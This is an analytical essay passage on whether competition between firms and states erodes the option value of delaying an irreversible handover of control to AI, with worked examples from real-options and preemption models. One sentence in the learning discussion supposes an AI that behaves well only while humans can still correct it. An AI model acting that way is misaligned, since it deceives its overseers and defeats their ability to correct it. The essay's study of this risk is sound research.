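# Does Competition Destroy the Option Value of Keeping Human Control over AI?

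## What is the option value of keeping human control?

Companies, armies and governments already let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make some of their decisions. They could go further and give AI control over decisions that people could not later reclaim. Even if this step looks good on balance, it may be worth delaying, because whoever waits may learn something that changes the decision. Economists call the gain from waiting an option value because, like the buyer of a financial option, the actor has the right, but not the obligation, to act later. They developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s for forests, canals and factories, and in most of the early work a single owner makes the choice and can wait indefinitely. Companies and states that compete over AI may not have that freedom. How much value competition can destroy depends on how much a single owner would gain by waiting,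 so this section starts with that case.

### Handing over control and ordinary use

Handing over control means giving AI systems decision-making power that people can no longer take back without unacceptable loss or risk. A company whose engineers let an AI agent write code, and who read the code before release, has not handed over control in this sense, because the engineers can write the code themselves if the agent does badly. A state with hostile neighbours would hand over control if it let AI run its air defences, dismissed the officers who used to do it, and needed two years to train replacements. It might keep the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would leave it dangerously exposed until the new officers were ready.

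*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) formally models ordinary, reversible use of AI. A supervisor runs a project either with a human in charge and AI assisting, or with the AI alone, which is cheaper but less reliable. The supervisor can switch in either direction for a fee each time. In simulations, a policy that switched back and forth in response to past errors scored higher than either permanent human control or permanent AI autonomy.

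There is no reason to delay a decision that can be reversed without any loss. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* shows that uncertainty has no effect on when to invest if the owner can undo the project completely. The owner only has to compare today's revenue with today's cost of capital.

Apollo Research draws the boundary more widely. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* uses "AI Handoff" for the process by which humans hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems, which includes reversible transfers. Irreversibility is also hard to define. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that any loss is in a sense irreversible. Irreversibility also comes in degrees. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a felled forest, where a secondary forest may grow back that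 looks much like the old one but has a different ecology.

The definition therefore depends largely on what counts as an "acceptable cost". A cost that a large state can bear to regain control may ruin a small company, and a delegation can gradually pass the point where the cost of reversing it is acceptable without anyone deciding that it should.

### Quasi-option value

Two papers founded the theory. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural areas whose future value is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Analysts commonly replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and compared the totals. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions more often than they should.

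Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, who admits to having used the averaging method too, sets the argument out in two periods. The owner of a piece of land either develops it now or preserves it for the time being. Development now settles the second period as well. Preservation leaves a choice for the second period, and by then the owner has learned what each use is worth. Write B(1) for the second-period benefit of developed land and B(0) for that of preserved land, both unknown today. An owner who preserves now and expects to learn values the second period at

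E[max{B(0), B(1)}],

which is the average, over all the ways things may turn out, of the better use. An owner who expects to learn nothing must in effect pick the later use today, and values the second period at

max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]},

the better of the two averages. The informed owner can never do worse on average, since that owner could always copy the uninformed choice. Quasi-option value is the difference between the two expressions: the part of the gain from waiting that comes from information expected before the choice.

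Option value affects a decision only if four conditions hold. The owner must be uncertain, because otherwise the two expressions are equal. The step must be irreversible, because otherwise the owner could take it now and correct it later. Information must arrive in the meantime; as the OECD chapter observes, delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance. Finally, the owner must be able to wait. Fisher stresses that learning and the freedom to wait have no value without each other.

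For AI, uncertainty and irreversibility are easy to grant, but learning is more doubtful. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whatever the owner does, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made explicit in *Quasi-Option Value* when replying to a critic. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the opposite case, where only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, brings new information. Charlier finds that the argument for waiting can then disappear.

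Much depends on which case AI resembles. Reversible use produces some evidence about how an AI will behave, though one could argue that nobody can know how it behaves with unchecked power until it has some. Yan and colleagues examined 163 recorded sessions of coding agents and 950 benchmark runs, and found in both that an agent's earlier errors helped predict its later ones. But the analysis is exploratory, the errors are mostly minor ones such as a wrong file path, and the results can't show how a system would behave once nobody could correct it. A system that could tell whether people were still able to correct it might behave well until they no longer could. Supervised use will probably answer many questions about AI but leave this one partly open.

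The theory holds for all-or-nothing choices, but the prospect of learning does not always favour holding back when an owner can choose how much to commit and the benefits do not rise in proportion to the commitment. This further limit matters for AI because actors can hand over control one area at a time.

### A worked example

Suppose that an AI system is trustworthy with probability 0.6. An actor that hands control to it gains 100 if it is trustworthy and loses 100 if it is not. Keeping control for good yields 0. Handing over now is then worth

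0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

An actor that had to choose now or never should go ahead. But let the actor wait one period and find out for certain which kind of system it has. It then hands over only if the system is trustworthy. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a gain one period away counts for nine tenths of the same gain today, waiting is worth

0.9 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0) = 54.

Waiting adds 34.

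Waiting is better than handing over now only because it removes a 0.4 chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 40. This holds even for an actor that compares only averages and weighs a loss of 100 exactly as heavily as a gain of 100. An actor that dreaded the loss would have an additional reason to wait. Henry's proof also covers risk-neutral decision makers. Fisher warns against confusing this result with an older "option value" in environmental economics, which does depend on risk aversion and can be negative.

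The figure of 34 is net of the loss from delay. An actor that waited and learned nothing would hand over control one period late, for 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is 2 less than it would get by handing over immediately. Learning raises the 18 to 54, so the quasi-option value is 36, and subtracting the 2 lost to delay leaves 34. Fisher held that the value of the information and the value of being able to postpone are formally the same, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they differ. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already postponed the decision, while the value of being able to postpone also accounts for the loss from delay. The gap is small here but could be large for AI, since an actor that waits goes without whatever the system would have produced in the meantime. A large quasi-option value therefore doesn't prove that waiting is right.

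With these payoffs, the case for waiting is fairly robust. Waiting is better until the actor is about 91% confident that the system is trustworthy, and for any discount factor above one third. The result is more sensitive to how well the actor learns. If the actor's test is right 80% of the time, for both trustworthy and untrustworthy systems, waiting is worth 36 and adds only 16. If the test is right about 62% of the time, waiting adds nothing.

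Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter makes this point about global warming. Postponing expensive measures keeps money free for other uses but lets the warming continue, so acting and waiting both involve irreversible losses. Deaths from a disease that AI would have helped to cure are the same kind of loss, and they must be counted against waiting.

The size of quasi-option value in practice is unclear even for the environment. The OECD chapter cites work on Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. It also cites a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, in which the compensation respondents implicitly wanted for giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of their average willingness to pay. We can infer little about AI from results this different,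 except that quasi-option value is not necessarily large.

### When a single owner should commit

News seldom arrives all at once, as it does in the example. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, let the value of a project change continuously instead. Call V the present value of the project's benefits if the owner commits today, and C the fixed cost of committing. V follows a geometric Brownian motion, a process in which percentage changes are random:

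dV = αV dt + σV dz.

Here α is the expected growth rate, σ is the volatility, and dz is a random shock that averages zero. The owner's best policy is to wait until V first reaches a trigger level, V\*, and then commit.

Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, offer perhaps the most intuitive derivation. A higher trigger secures a larger net gain, but a later one, so the owner must discount it more heavily. If V stands at V₀ today and the owner plans to commit at some level X, the expected discount factor is (V₀/X)^β, and the plan is worth

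(V₀/X)^β × (X − C).

The X that makes this as large as possible is the trigger:

V\* = β/(β − 1) × C.

β is roughly the percentage by which the expected discount factor falls when the owner holds out for a 1% higher trigger. Dixit and colleagues compare it with the price elasticity that a monopolist faces. Just as a firm that loses many customers when it raises its price settles for a thin margin, an owner with a high β settles for a trigger not far above the cost.

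To calculate β, write ρ for the interest rate and δ = ρ − α for the cost of waiting, the amount by which V's expected growth falls short of the interest rate. Then

β = ½ − (ρ − δ)/σ² + √{[(ρ − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2ρ/σ²}.

With an interest rate of 4%, a cost of waiting of 4% and a volatility of 20%, ρ − δ is zero, σ² is 0.04, and β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. The trigger is therefore twice the cost. Under the usual rule of going ahead as soon as benefits exceed costs, the owner would commit at half that level.

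The trade-off is easiest to see with a cost of 100 and a project worth exactly 100 today:

| Level at which the owner commits | Net gain at that moment | Expected discount factor | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 110 | 10 | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.44 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25.0 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.11 | 22.2 |

The right to commit later is worth 25, even though committing today would gain nothing. McDonald and Siegel report the same 25 cents per dollar of cost from one of their simulations, and 6.3 cents if the benefits shrink by an expected 5% a year. They found that under "surprisingly reasonable" assumptions, it can be optimal to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. In the table, committing moderately early loses little of the option's value. An owner who commits when the benefits reach 150 keeps almost nine tenths of it, but one who commits at 110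 keeps only a third.

More uncertainty raises the trigger. With the interest rate and the cost of waiting still at 4%, the trigger is 1.4 times the cost at 10% volatility and 3.7 times at 40%. As volatility approaches zero, the trigger falls to the cost, and the usual rule is correct.

For AI, V is what an actor expects to gain from handing over control, and C is what it gives up, chiefly the ability to correct mistakes. McDonald and Siegel define cost in a similarly broad way in their example of a canal through the Everglades, where it includes the lost parkland as well as the construction. They also apply the same mathematics to deciding when an owner should scrap a working asset, and giving up a working system of human decisions looks more like scrapping an asset than building a factory.

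The numbers apply less well to AI than the logic does. No price series exists for the trustworthiness of AI from which to estimate volatility, so "twice the cost" is an illustration, and no policy should rest on it. News about AI also tends to arrive in bursts. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) replaces the smooth movement of V with sudden jumps up and down. It models a single firm or agency that decides how long to research artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than narrow AI, before launching a product. The option to postpone remains despite the jumps. But launching a product is not handing over control, and the decision maker in the model considers only its own profits and costs, whereas a bad handover could harm people who had no say in it.

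### A right to take control back

Many realistic cases lie between a handover of control that can't be reversed and one that can be reversed without loss. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) shows that an option to disinvest later raises the incentive to invest now. For the same reason, a right to take control back lowers the value of waiting, because it limits the damage that waiting would avoid if the handover went badly.

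Suppose the actor in the worked example can recover control from an untrustworthy system after losing 30 instead of 100. Handing over control now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 48. Waiting is still worth 54, so it adds only 6. If the loss is 15, waiting adds nothing, and if the loss is smaller, the actor should hand over control at once. In the extreme case that McDonald and Siegel describe, an owner can always recover the cost, and waiting has no value.

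The ability to return to human control may decay once an AI system is adopted. People who stop making a kind of decision lose the skill, and organisations cut the staff and rebuild their routines around the new system. This weakens the respectable case that advocates of early adoption can make for going ahead once there is a good way to reverse the decision. In the model that Yan and colleagues use, the human controller stays reliable and the supervisor notices errors promptly. They acknowledge that with slower detection, errors could accumulate before a human steps in.

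If humans can take back control only half the time, the expected loss in the bad case rises from 30 to 65. Handing over now is then worth 34, and waiting is worth 20 more. An actor that still assumed it could take back control as reliably as before would put the gain from waiting at 6, and a small extra loss from delay would be enough to make it hand over too early.

All of these calculations, including the 34 in the worked example, assume that the choice will still be there when the actor returns to it. McDonald and Siegel's leading example is a monopolist with an option that never expires, protected from competition by a patent or a trade secret. They also found that a greater chance of the project's value suddenly dropping to zero has the same effect as a higher interest rate, which lowers the trigger. But that chance is fixed from outside, whereas a rival chooses when to move and may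 move sooner because it expects the actor to do so. *Real options in strategic investment games between two asymmetric firms* (Kong and Kwok, 2006) cites a finding that the threat of preemption, where a firm moves early so that its rival cannot move first, can eliminate the option value of waiting.

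## How does a rival's move destroy the value of waiting?

An owner without rivals who waits loses only what the project would have earned in the meantime, but with a rival, the project may have shrunk or disappeared by the time the owner decides. How much value is lost depends on which of four effects the rival's move has on an owner who is still waiting.

### Four channels

In the simplest case, the rival takes the opportunity that a company was waiting to decide on. *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* (Lambrecht and Perraudin, 1999) gives the example of Wal-Mart, which in the 1960s and 1970s opened discount stores in towns too small to support two. A competitor still deciding whether to enter such a town lost the chance once Wal-Mart had built there, but lost nothing else. Something similar could happen with AI if a market goes permanently to whichever company first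 lets AI run a service without human approval. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) takes the extreme case, assuming but not showing that whoever comes second to artificial general intelligence gets almost nothing.

A rival's lead can also leave a firm's option intact but make each further period of waiting more costly. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) models two firms that already share a market and can each pay for an upgrade. In its numerical example, a firm earns 0.25 per unit of demand while neither has upgraded, but only 0.1 once its rival alone has. The formulas imply that two firms holding out together would upgrade when demand reached 24.6, whereas a firm whose rival had already upgraded would follow at 15.4. Having the upgrade when the rival also has it is worth the same in both cases, so the firm left behind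 moves sooner because it earns less while it waits. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise assumes that an AI developer's profits fall as a rival's technology advances.

If the losses are large enough, they drive the waiting actor out. A company that goes bankrupt loses what it already had as well as its option, and so does a state that loses a war. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, finds that an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to preempt rivals, depending on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader. The fear of being driven out doesn't always hurry an actor, though. In a model described in *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, by Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010), the first firm to enter a market loses all of it when a second firm follows. When demand is already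 high, a firm won't enter first, because the second would follow too soon.

Finally, waiting protects an actor only from its own mistakes. If a rival hands control to an untrustworthy system, the damage may also reach companies and countries that kept people in charge. In both Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster harms every actor.

### How likely must the rival be to move?

The worked example can show how much these differences matter. In it, an AI system was trustworthy with probability 0.6, handing over control at once was worth 20, and waiting one period to find out was worth 54. Now add a rival that hands over control during the wait with probability q, to a system with the same 0.6 chance of being trustworthy. Assume that the rival moves right at the start of the wait, if it moves at all, and that it stays out if the actor goes first. Write X for what the waiting actor can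 expect if the rival moves. Waiting is then worth

(1 − q) × 54 + q × X.

It stops paying when this falls to 20, which happens at

q = 34 / (54 − X).

| What the waiting actor gets if the rival moves | X | Waiting stops paying at |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | q = 0.63 |
| Nothing, and it suffers the rival's failure | −40 | q = 0.36 |
| Half the prize, and it suffers the rival's failure | −10 | q = 0.53 |
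| Half the prize, with no exposure to failure | 30 | never |

An actor that would lose the whole prize to a faster rival should still wait unless the rival is well over 50% likely to move. That threshold is much lower if the rival's failure would also harm the actor, because the rival's move then creates a 0.4 chance that the actor loses 100 even if it waits. In the last row, waiting is better even if the rival is certain to move, because the actor can expect 30 from coming second and only 20 from going first without knowing what kind of system it has.

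The same formula covers the other two channels. If a rival's move would bankrupt an actor whose existing business is worth 40, X is −40 and waiting stops being worthwhile at 0.36, the same threshold as with a shared failure. If the move instead leaves the option intact but costs the actor c in lost income during the wait, X is 54 − c and the threshold is 34/c. Waiting is then worthwhile whatever the rival does as long as c is below 34. Even a loss of 68, more than the option is worth, lowers the threshold only to 0.5. Falling behind for a single period therefore justifies an irreversible step only if it is very expensive, though the losses add up if the wait is long.

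One questionable assumption is that the actor learns for certain what kind of system it has. If its test is right only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 36 instead of 54. The threshold then drops from 0.63 to 0.44 if the actor gets nothing when the rival moves, and from 0.36 to 0.21 if it also suffers from the rival's failure. A rival therefore weakens the case for waiting more when the actor expects to learn less.

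The other assumption is that going first stops the rival. If the rival would hand over control anyway, the actor faces the danger of the rival's failure whether or not it waits. That danger is then no reason to hurry, and the threshold rises from 0.36 back to 0.63. An actor that wants to move first to prevent a rival's disaster needs some reason to think its move would prevent it.

### A rival as a random event

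The example allows only one wait, of unspecified length. In the continuous model, the owner can commit at any time, and the simplest way to add a rival is as an accident that may destroy the option. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues credit this approach to work by Trigeorgis in 1991. λ is the yearly rate at which the option disappears. A rate of 10% a year means roughly a 10% chance of losing the option in the first year, but a rate of 50% means a chance of about 39%, because the risk applies continuously, and only while the option still exists.

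An owner who plans to commit later must now discount the gain twice, once for the delay and once for the chance that the option will have gone. As McDonald and Siegel found, the risk of sudden loss works like a higher interest rate, so β becomes the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ + λ,

and the trigger is still β/(β − 1) times the cost. With the earlier parameters (an interest rate and a cost of waiting of 4%, and a volatility of 20%), α is zero and the results are as follows. The last column gives the value of the option when the project is worth exactly its cost of 100.

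| Yearly rate of loss | β | Trigger, as a multiple of cost | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 3.19 | 1.46 | 13.7 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 1.33 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 5.72 | 1.21 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 7.73 | 1.15 | 5.1 |

A loss rate of only 10% a year removes nearly half of the option's value and more than half of the margin over cost that the owner would otherwise demand. Each further increase has a smaller effect. Even at 100% a year, the owner should wait until the benefits are 15% above the cost, because waiting a little longer adds only a little risk.

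An owner who ignored the rival and kept to the lone owner's trigger of 2.00 would have an option worth 10.9 instead of 13.7 at a loss rate of 10%, and 1.9 instead of 7.1 at a rate of 50%. So the theory supports neither ignoring rivals nor rushing to commit as soon as one appears.

Trigeorgis also considered competition that the owner can foresee, which steadily adds to the cost of waiting. Business writers, according to Lambrecht and Perraudin, compare this to the dividends on a share, which go to the share's owner and not to someone who holds an option to buy it. Raising the cost of waiting from 4% to 14% cuts the trigger to 1.19, well below the 1.46 produced by a 10% yearly rate of losing everything, even though the expected yearly loss of project value is the same. An owner facing a sudden loss keeps the complete option until the loss happens, and the project's value may still rise to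 the trigger. Steady erosion continually pulls that value away from the trigger, and the option loses about β% of its value for each 1% that the project loses. For a company that is gradually falling behind competitors, this erosion could matter more than the remote chance that one of them takes the entire market.

Both calculations treat the timing of the rival's move as independent of what the actor does. They might suit an actor worried about a secret programme that it can neither observe nor influence. But Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues object that such calculations don't explain why competitors enter when they do. A rival with the same information as the actor will move when it finds moving worthwhile, which depends partly on when it expects the actor to move.

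### Two rivals that watch each other

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) worked out what happens when two firms anticipate each other in this way. Their model has no uncertainty, but the firms have a reason to wait because the cost of the new technology falls over time. However, Steg (2018) explains in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* that a firm that adopts irreversibly can deter the other from adopting soon, since the second adopter would face a competitor that will not withdraw. The first adopter therefore has a temporary monopoly, so each firm tries to adopt first.

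Irreversibility gives a lone owner a reason to wait, but between rivals it also makes going first profitable. If a company could easily undo handing control to AI, its rival would have less reason to hold back after the company moved.

Smets introduced uncertainty in 1991, in what Huisman and colleagues call the first model of this kind with several decision makers. In Dixit and Pindyck's later, simplified version, two identical actors can each pay a fixed cost, here set at 1, to move. An actor earns nothing until it moves, then Y a year while it is alone and Y/2 a year once both have moved. Y fluctuates at random with a volatility of 20% and no expected growth, and the interest rate is 4%, so β is again 2. For AI, Y would be the yearly benefit to the only actor that has handed over control, and the cost of 1 would be the value of the human control it gives up.

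Without a rival, an actor that commits earns Y a year, which is worth Y/0.04 = 25Y. It should commit once this reaches twice the cost, at Y = 0.08.

To solve the game, begin with the actor that moves second. The follower has nobody left to fear, so it can wait like a lone owner, but it will earn only half as much. Its income will be worth 12.5Y, which reaches twice the cost at Y = 0.16. It then gains 2 − 1 = 1. Before that point, its position is worth this gain multiplied by the expected discount factor:

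F(Y) = (Y/0.16)².

The leader earns Y until the follower arrives at 0.16 and Y/2 from then on. When the follower arrives, the leader loses 0.08 a year, which is worth 2 at that moment. Moving first is therefore worth

L(Y) = 25Y − 1 − 2(Y/0.16)².

Here 25Y is what the leader would get if it stayed alone forever, 1 is the cost, and the last term is the discounted loss from the follower's arrival.

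| Yearly profit Y | Worth of leading now | Worth of following | A lone owner's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | −0.13 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 0.053 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.060 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 0.080 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Suppose both actors intend to wait until profit reaches 0.08, as a lone owner would. At that level, leading is worth 0.50 and following only 0.25, so either actor would do better by moving at 0.079. Its rival can foresee this and would move at 0.078. They keep undercutting each other until leading is worth no more than following. Setting L(Y) equal to F(Y) and writing z for Y/0.16 gives

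3z² − 4z + 1 = 0,

with solutions z = 1/3 and z = 1. The higher solution is the level at which the follower enters. The lower one, Y = 0.053, is the preemption point. Below it, following is better than leading and both actors wait. When profit reaches it, one of them moves and the other waits until profit has risen to three times that level. In this version of the game, where an actor that has not moved has no income to protect, preemption is the only equilibrium.

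### Rent equalisation

At the preemption point, moving first and letting the rival go first are each worth 0.11, so the option value of waiting is zero. This is rent equalisation, in which competition between the actors removes the whole advantage of going first. A lone owner facing the same profit of 0.053 would have an option worth 0.44, four times as much. It would gain by waiting, because committing at once would bring only 0.33.

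Haste accounts for only part of the lost value. Huisman and colleagues point out that if the two rivals could commit in advance to who would lead, the leader could move at the time that suits it best. Here, it would wait until profit reached 0.08, the lone owner's trigger. At a profit of 0.053, the leader's position would then be worth 0.22, half of the lone owner's 0.44. The other half is lost because a second actor will eventually share the profit, which would happen even without a race. Preemption then destroys half of the remaining 0.22.

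Lambrecht and Perraudin ask why two firms that know everything about each other, and are about to destroy this much value, don't agree to split it. Huisman and colleagues answer that neither firm would accept the follower's role without a payment, and that the leader has no reason to pay once it has made its irreversible move. Such a payment would also be illegal between competing companies. This answer is convincing for a single payment between firms that cannot make binding contracts, but it doesn't rule out other arrangements.

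Even without an agreement, competition doesn't end all waiting. Allowing for the follower's later arrival, the leader would break even at a profit of 0.047, but it moves at 0.053, somewhat later than it would under the usual rule. Steg likewise finds that preemption removes the value of waiting only when conditions are good enough. Several well-known papers had not fully proved that firms should wait when conditions are worse, and Steg supplies the missing arguments.

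The follower waits longer than a lone owner would, until 0.16 instead of 0.08. Competition therefore brings the first irreversible move forward but delays the second. In an ordinary market, the later second move might partly make up for the earlier first one. But if a single handover of control were enough to endanger everyone, the follower's waiting would do little good, and society would lose its option with the first move, at 0.053.

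How far this example applies to AI depends on what the actors are waiting to learn. In the game, both watch the same profit figure, and neither learns whether an AI system is trustworthy, either from its own tests or from what happens to the leader. If they could learn this by waiting, a lone owner and a follower could both have much stronger reasons to wait than they do here.

### The share left for the follower

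Now suppose that the winner takes everything. Following is worth nothing, and the leader never loses its monopoly, so leading is worth 25Y − 1. Each actor tries to commit before the other, which lowers the trigger until leading is also worth nothing, at Y = 0.04. This is half the lone owner's trigger, and both rivals are back to the usual rule of committing as soon as the benefits cover the cost.

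The two cases belong to a simple pattern. Let each actor earn a share s of Y once both have moved. With the parameters used here, the first move comes at a profit of

0.08 / (2 − s),

and until then each actor's position is worth s² times a lone owner's. With s at one half, this gives the trigger of 0.053 and the remaining quarter of the value. If a second mover can still earn 90% of what it would have earned alone, the first move comes at 0.073 and each actor keeps 81% of the value. If it can earn only 25%, the first move comes at 0.046 and each keeps about 6%. The exact squares depend on β being 2, but the lesson is more general. A claim that competition destroys the value of waiting is largely a claim about how little is left for whoever comes second.

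The mechanism also works only if the second entrant reduces the first one's returns. Kong and Kwok show that when a second entrant raises those returns, for example because the two firms learn from each other, firms don't compete to enter first.

The winner-takes-all result is less severe if the rivals are unsure about each other. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's main model, the first firm to invest gets the whole market, but each knows only its own cost and has to guess at what level the other will move. The value of a plan to commit at some level is the lone owner's value for the same plan multiplied by the chance of getting there first. The best trigger, as a multiple of the level at which the firm breaks even, is

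(β + h) / (β + h − 1).

The parameter h measures the danger from the rival. When profit rises 1% above its previous high, a rival that has not yet moved does so with a probability of about h%. A firm that holds out for a 1% higher trigger therefore loses about h% of the expected gain, on top of the β% lost to discounting. With β at 2, the trigger is 2 times the break-even level if h is 0, 1.5 times if h is 1, and 1.17 times if h is 5. It falls to the break-even level only in the limit, as the firm becomes certain of the profit level at which its rival will move.

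In this model, each time the rival doesn't move at a new high, the firm learns that the rival is more patient than it had feared. This raises the option's value but doesn't change the firm's trigger. AI developers are surely uncertain about each other's intentions, so the model is probably closer to their situation than one in which both know everything. Secrecy doesn't always help, though, because an actor that greatly overestimates its rival's eagerness has a high h and moves early, even when the rival might have waited for years.

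### More than two rivals

In Lambrecht and Perraudin's model, additional rivals lower the trigger. With n rivals of the same kind, n × h replaces h, and as n grows without limit, the trigger falls to the break-even level. More rivals need not lower the trigger when later entrants can share the market. Fudenberg and Tirole show that rent equalisation does not hold in general for more than two firms. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues report a model by Bouis and others in which the first of three firms moves later than the first of two, though still earlier than a lone owner.

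Extending the numerical example to three actors, who each earn Y/3 once all have moved, shows why. The last one enters at 0.24. The second now has a rival to preempt, so it enters at 0.12 instead of 0.16. This shortens the first mover's time alone and makes leading less attractive, so the first move comes at 0.06 instead of 0.053. Yet at that point each position is worth only a ninth of what a lone owner would have, compared with a quarter when there were two actors. An actor may therefore wait longer and still gain less from waiting, so the level at which companies commit is a poor guide to how much of the option's value has survived.

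### When both move at once

So far, profit has risen gradually and the first actor has moved exactly at the preemption point. At that point the chance that both move together is zero. The game becomes messier if it begins at a higher level, where each actor wants to lead but would rather follow than have both move at once. Some economists assume that a coin toss decides who goes first. Huisman and colleagues let each actor choose a probability of moving instead. Writing M for what each gets if both move, they find that this probability is

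(L − F) / (L − M).

At a profit of 0.08 in the example, L is 0.50, F is 0.25 and M is zero, so each actor moves with probability one half. If neither moves, they immediately choose again. Three outcomes are equally likely: the first actor leads, the second leads, or both commit. If both commit, they have made a mistake, because the second mover should have waited until profit had doubled. At a profit of 0.06, the chance of this mistake is only about 9%, but each actor then loses a quarter of what it paid. Counting the mistakes, each actor's expected gain is again no more than the follower's. In Huisman and colleagues' own example, the chance of a mistake is 28%.

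A breakthrough could suddenly make handing over control to AI much more attractive. Gries and Naudé modelled progress in jumps for a single decision maker. With two rivals, a jump could carry the expected benefit straight past the preemption point. Both might then hand over control at the same time, even though each would have preferred to wait had it known that the other was about to move.

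## When does waiting keep its value despite rivals?

Rivals race to move first only if the first mover can keep its gain for a while, the other minds coming second, and each is a credible threat to the other. If one of these conditions fails, much of the value of waiting can survive, and two rivals may even wait longer than a lone owner would.

### A first move that sets off the race

In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) studied two firms competing for the same patent, whose value changes at random. Each can pay a fixed cost to start a research project, which may then succeed at any moment. The first firm to succeed takes the whole patent. Starting first only gives a firm some time to research alone, and if it has found nothing when the second firm starts, both are equally likely to win from then on.

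The first firm's start also makes the second firm less willing to wait, because the second firm's option may now vanish on any day. Weeds calls preemption "double-edged" because the leader's move speeds up the response and shortens its lead. A firm that foresees this may prefer not to start. Weeds compares the two firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

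Write λ for the yearly rate at which an active project succeeds, ρ for the interest rate and C for the cost of research. If the patent's value has no expected growth, a lone firm starts when the patent is worth

β/(β − 1) × (ρ + λ)/λ × C,

and two firms that hold back together start when it is worth

β/(β − 1) × (ρ + 2λ)/λ × C.

The second level is higher because a rival's project doubles the rate at which the race ends without improving a firm's own research. With an interest rate of 4%, a success rate of 10% a year and a research cost of 1, Weeds's formulas give these triggers:

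| Patent value at which research starts | Volatility 20% | Volatility 40% |
|---|---|---|
| A lone firm | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| The first of two racing firms | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| The second of two racing firms | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Two firms that hold back together | 4.8 | 9.0 |

At 20% volatility, the firms can't sustain the joint waiting in the last row. When the patent is worth 2, breaking away is worth 0.25 to a firm and holding back only 0.17, so they race. At 40%, breaking away is never worth quite as much as holding back, and both firms can wait until the patent is worth 9.0, well past the point at which a lone firm would have started. Each then keeps 48% of a lone firm's value, compared with 26% if they race. Joint waiting becomes sustainable at a volatility just below 40%. In Weeds's own calculations, a higher interest rate and a lower success rate also favour holding back. If research succeeds almost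 as soon as it starts, the contest becomes the winner-takes-all race of the previous section.

Even at 40% volatility, racing remains an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to start early does better by starting early too. Weeds argues that firms would settle on the outcome better for both, and calls the race in this case "somewhat irrational". That seems optimistic for rivals who distrust each other. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* offers some reassurance. In its model, two firms can invest repeatedly, and joint adoption becomes the only equilibrium when demand is volatile enough.

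Holding back together isn't ideal for the firms either. If they planned jointly at 40% volatility, they would start one project when the patent was worth 5.5 and the other only when it reached 17.6. Without joint planning, they wait too long and then both start at once. In the AI case, both actors would hand over control at the same time, so neither could learn from the other's experience.

Weeds's result would carry over to AI if the first handover of control provoked a quick response and gave no lasting lead. A state might keep officers in command of its air defences because it expected that, if it automated them, its adversary would do the same within weeks. But Weeds notes that if research becomes more productive with experience, the leader's advantage is permanent and the incentive to preempt is stronger. An AI system that sped up its owner's further progress would have this effect.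 The response must also be fast. Weeds (1999), an earlier version of the paper, explicitly assumes that a firm can react instantly and so loses almost nothing by copying a rival. An actor that would need two years to follow, or that might not notice the first move, would not deter a rival in this way.

### Little to gain from going first

Fudenberg and Tirole had already found, in their model without uncertainty, that both firms can adopt the new technology together, at the late date that suits them best, if the gain from preemption is small enough. *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly* (Pawlina and Kort, 2004) makes "small enough" precise for two firms that already earn profits and face random demand. If the firms are identical and β is 2, as in most of the earlier examples, the extra profit that a leader earns before its rival catches up must be no more than twice the profit that the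 rival loses by being behind.

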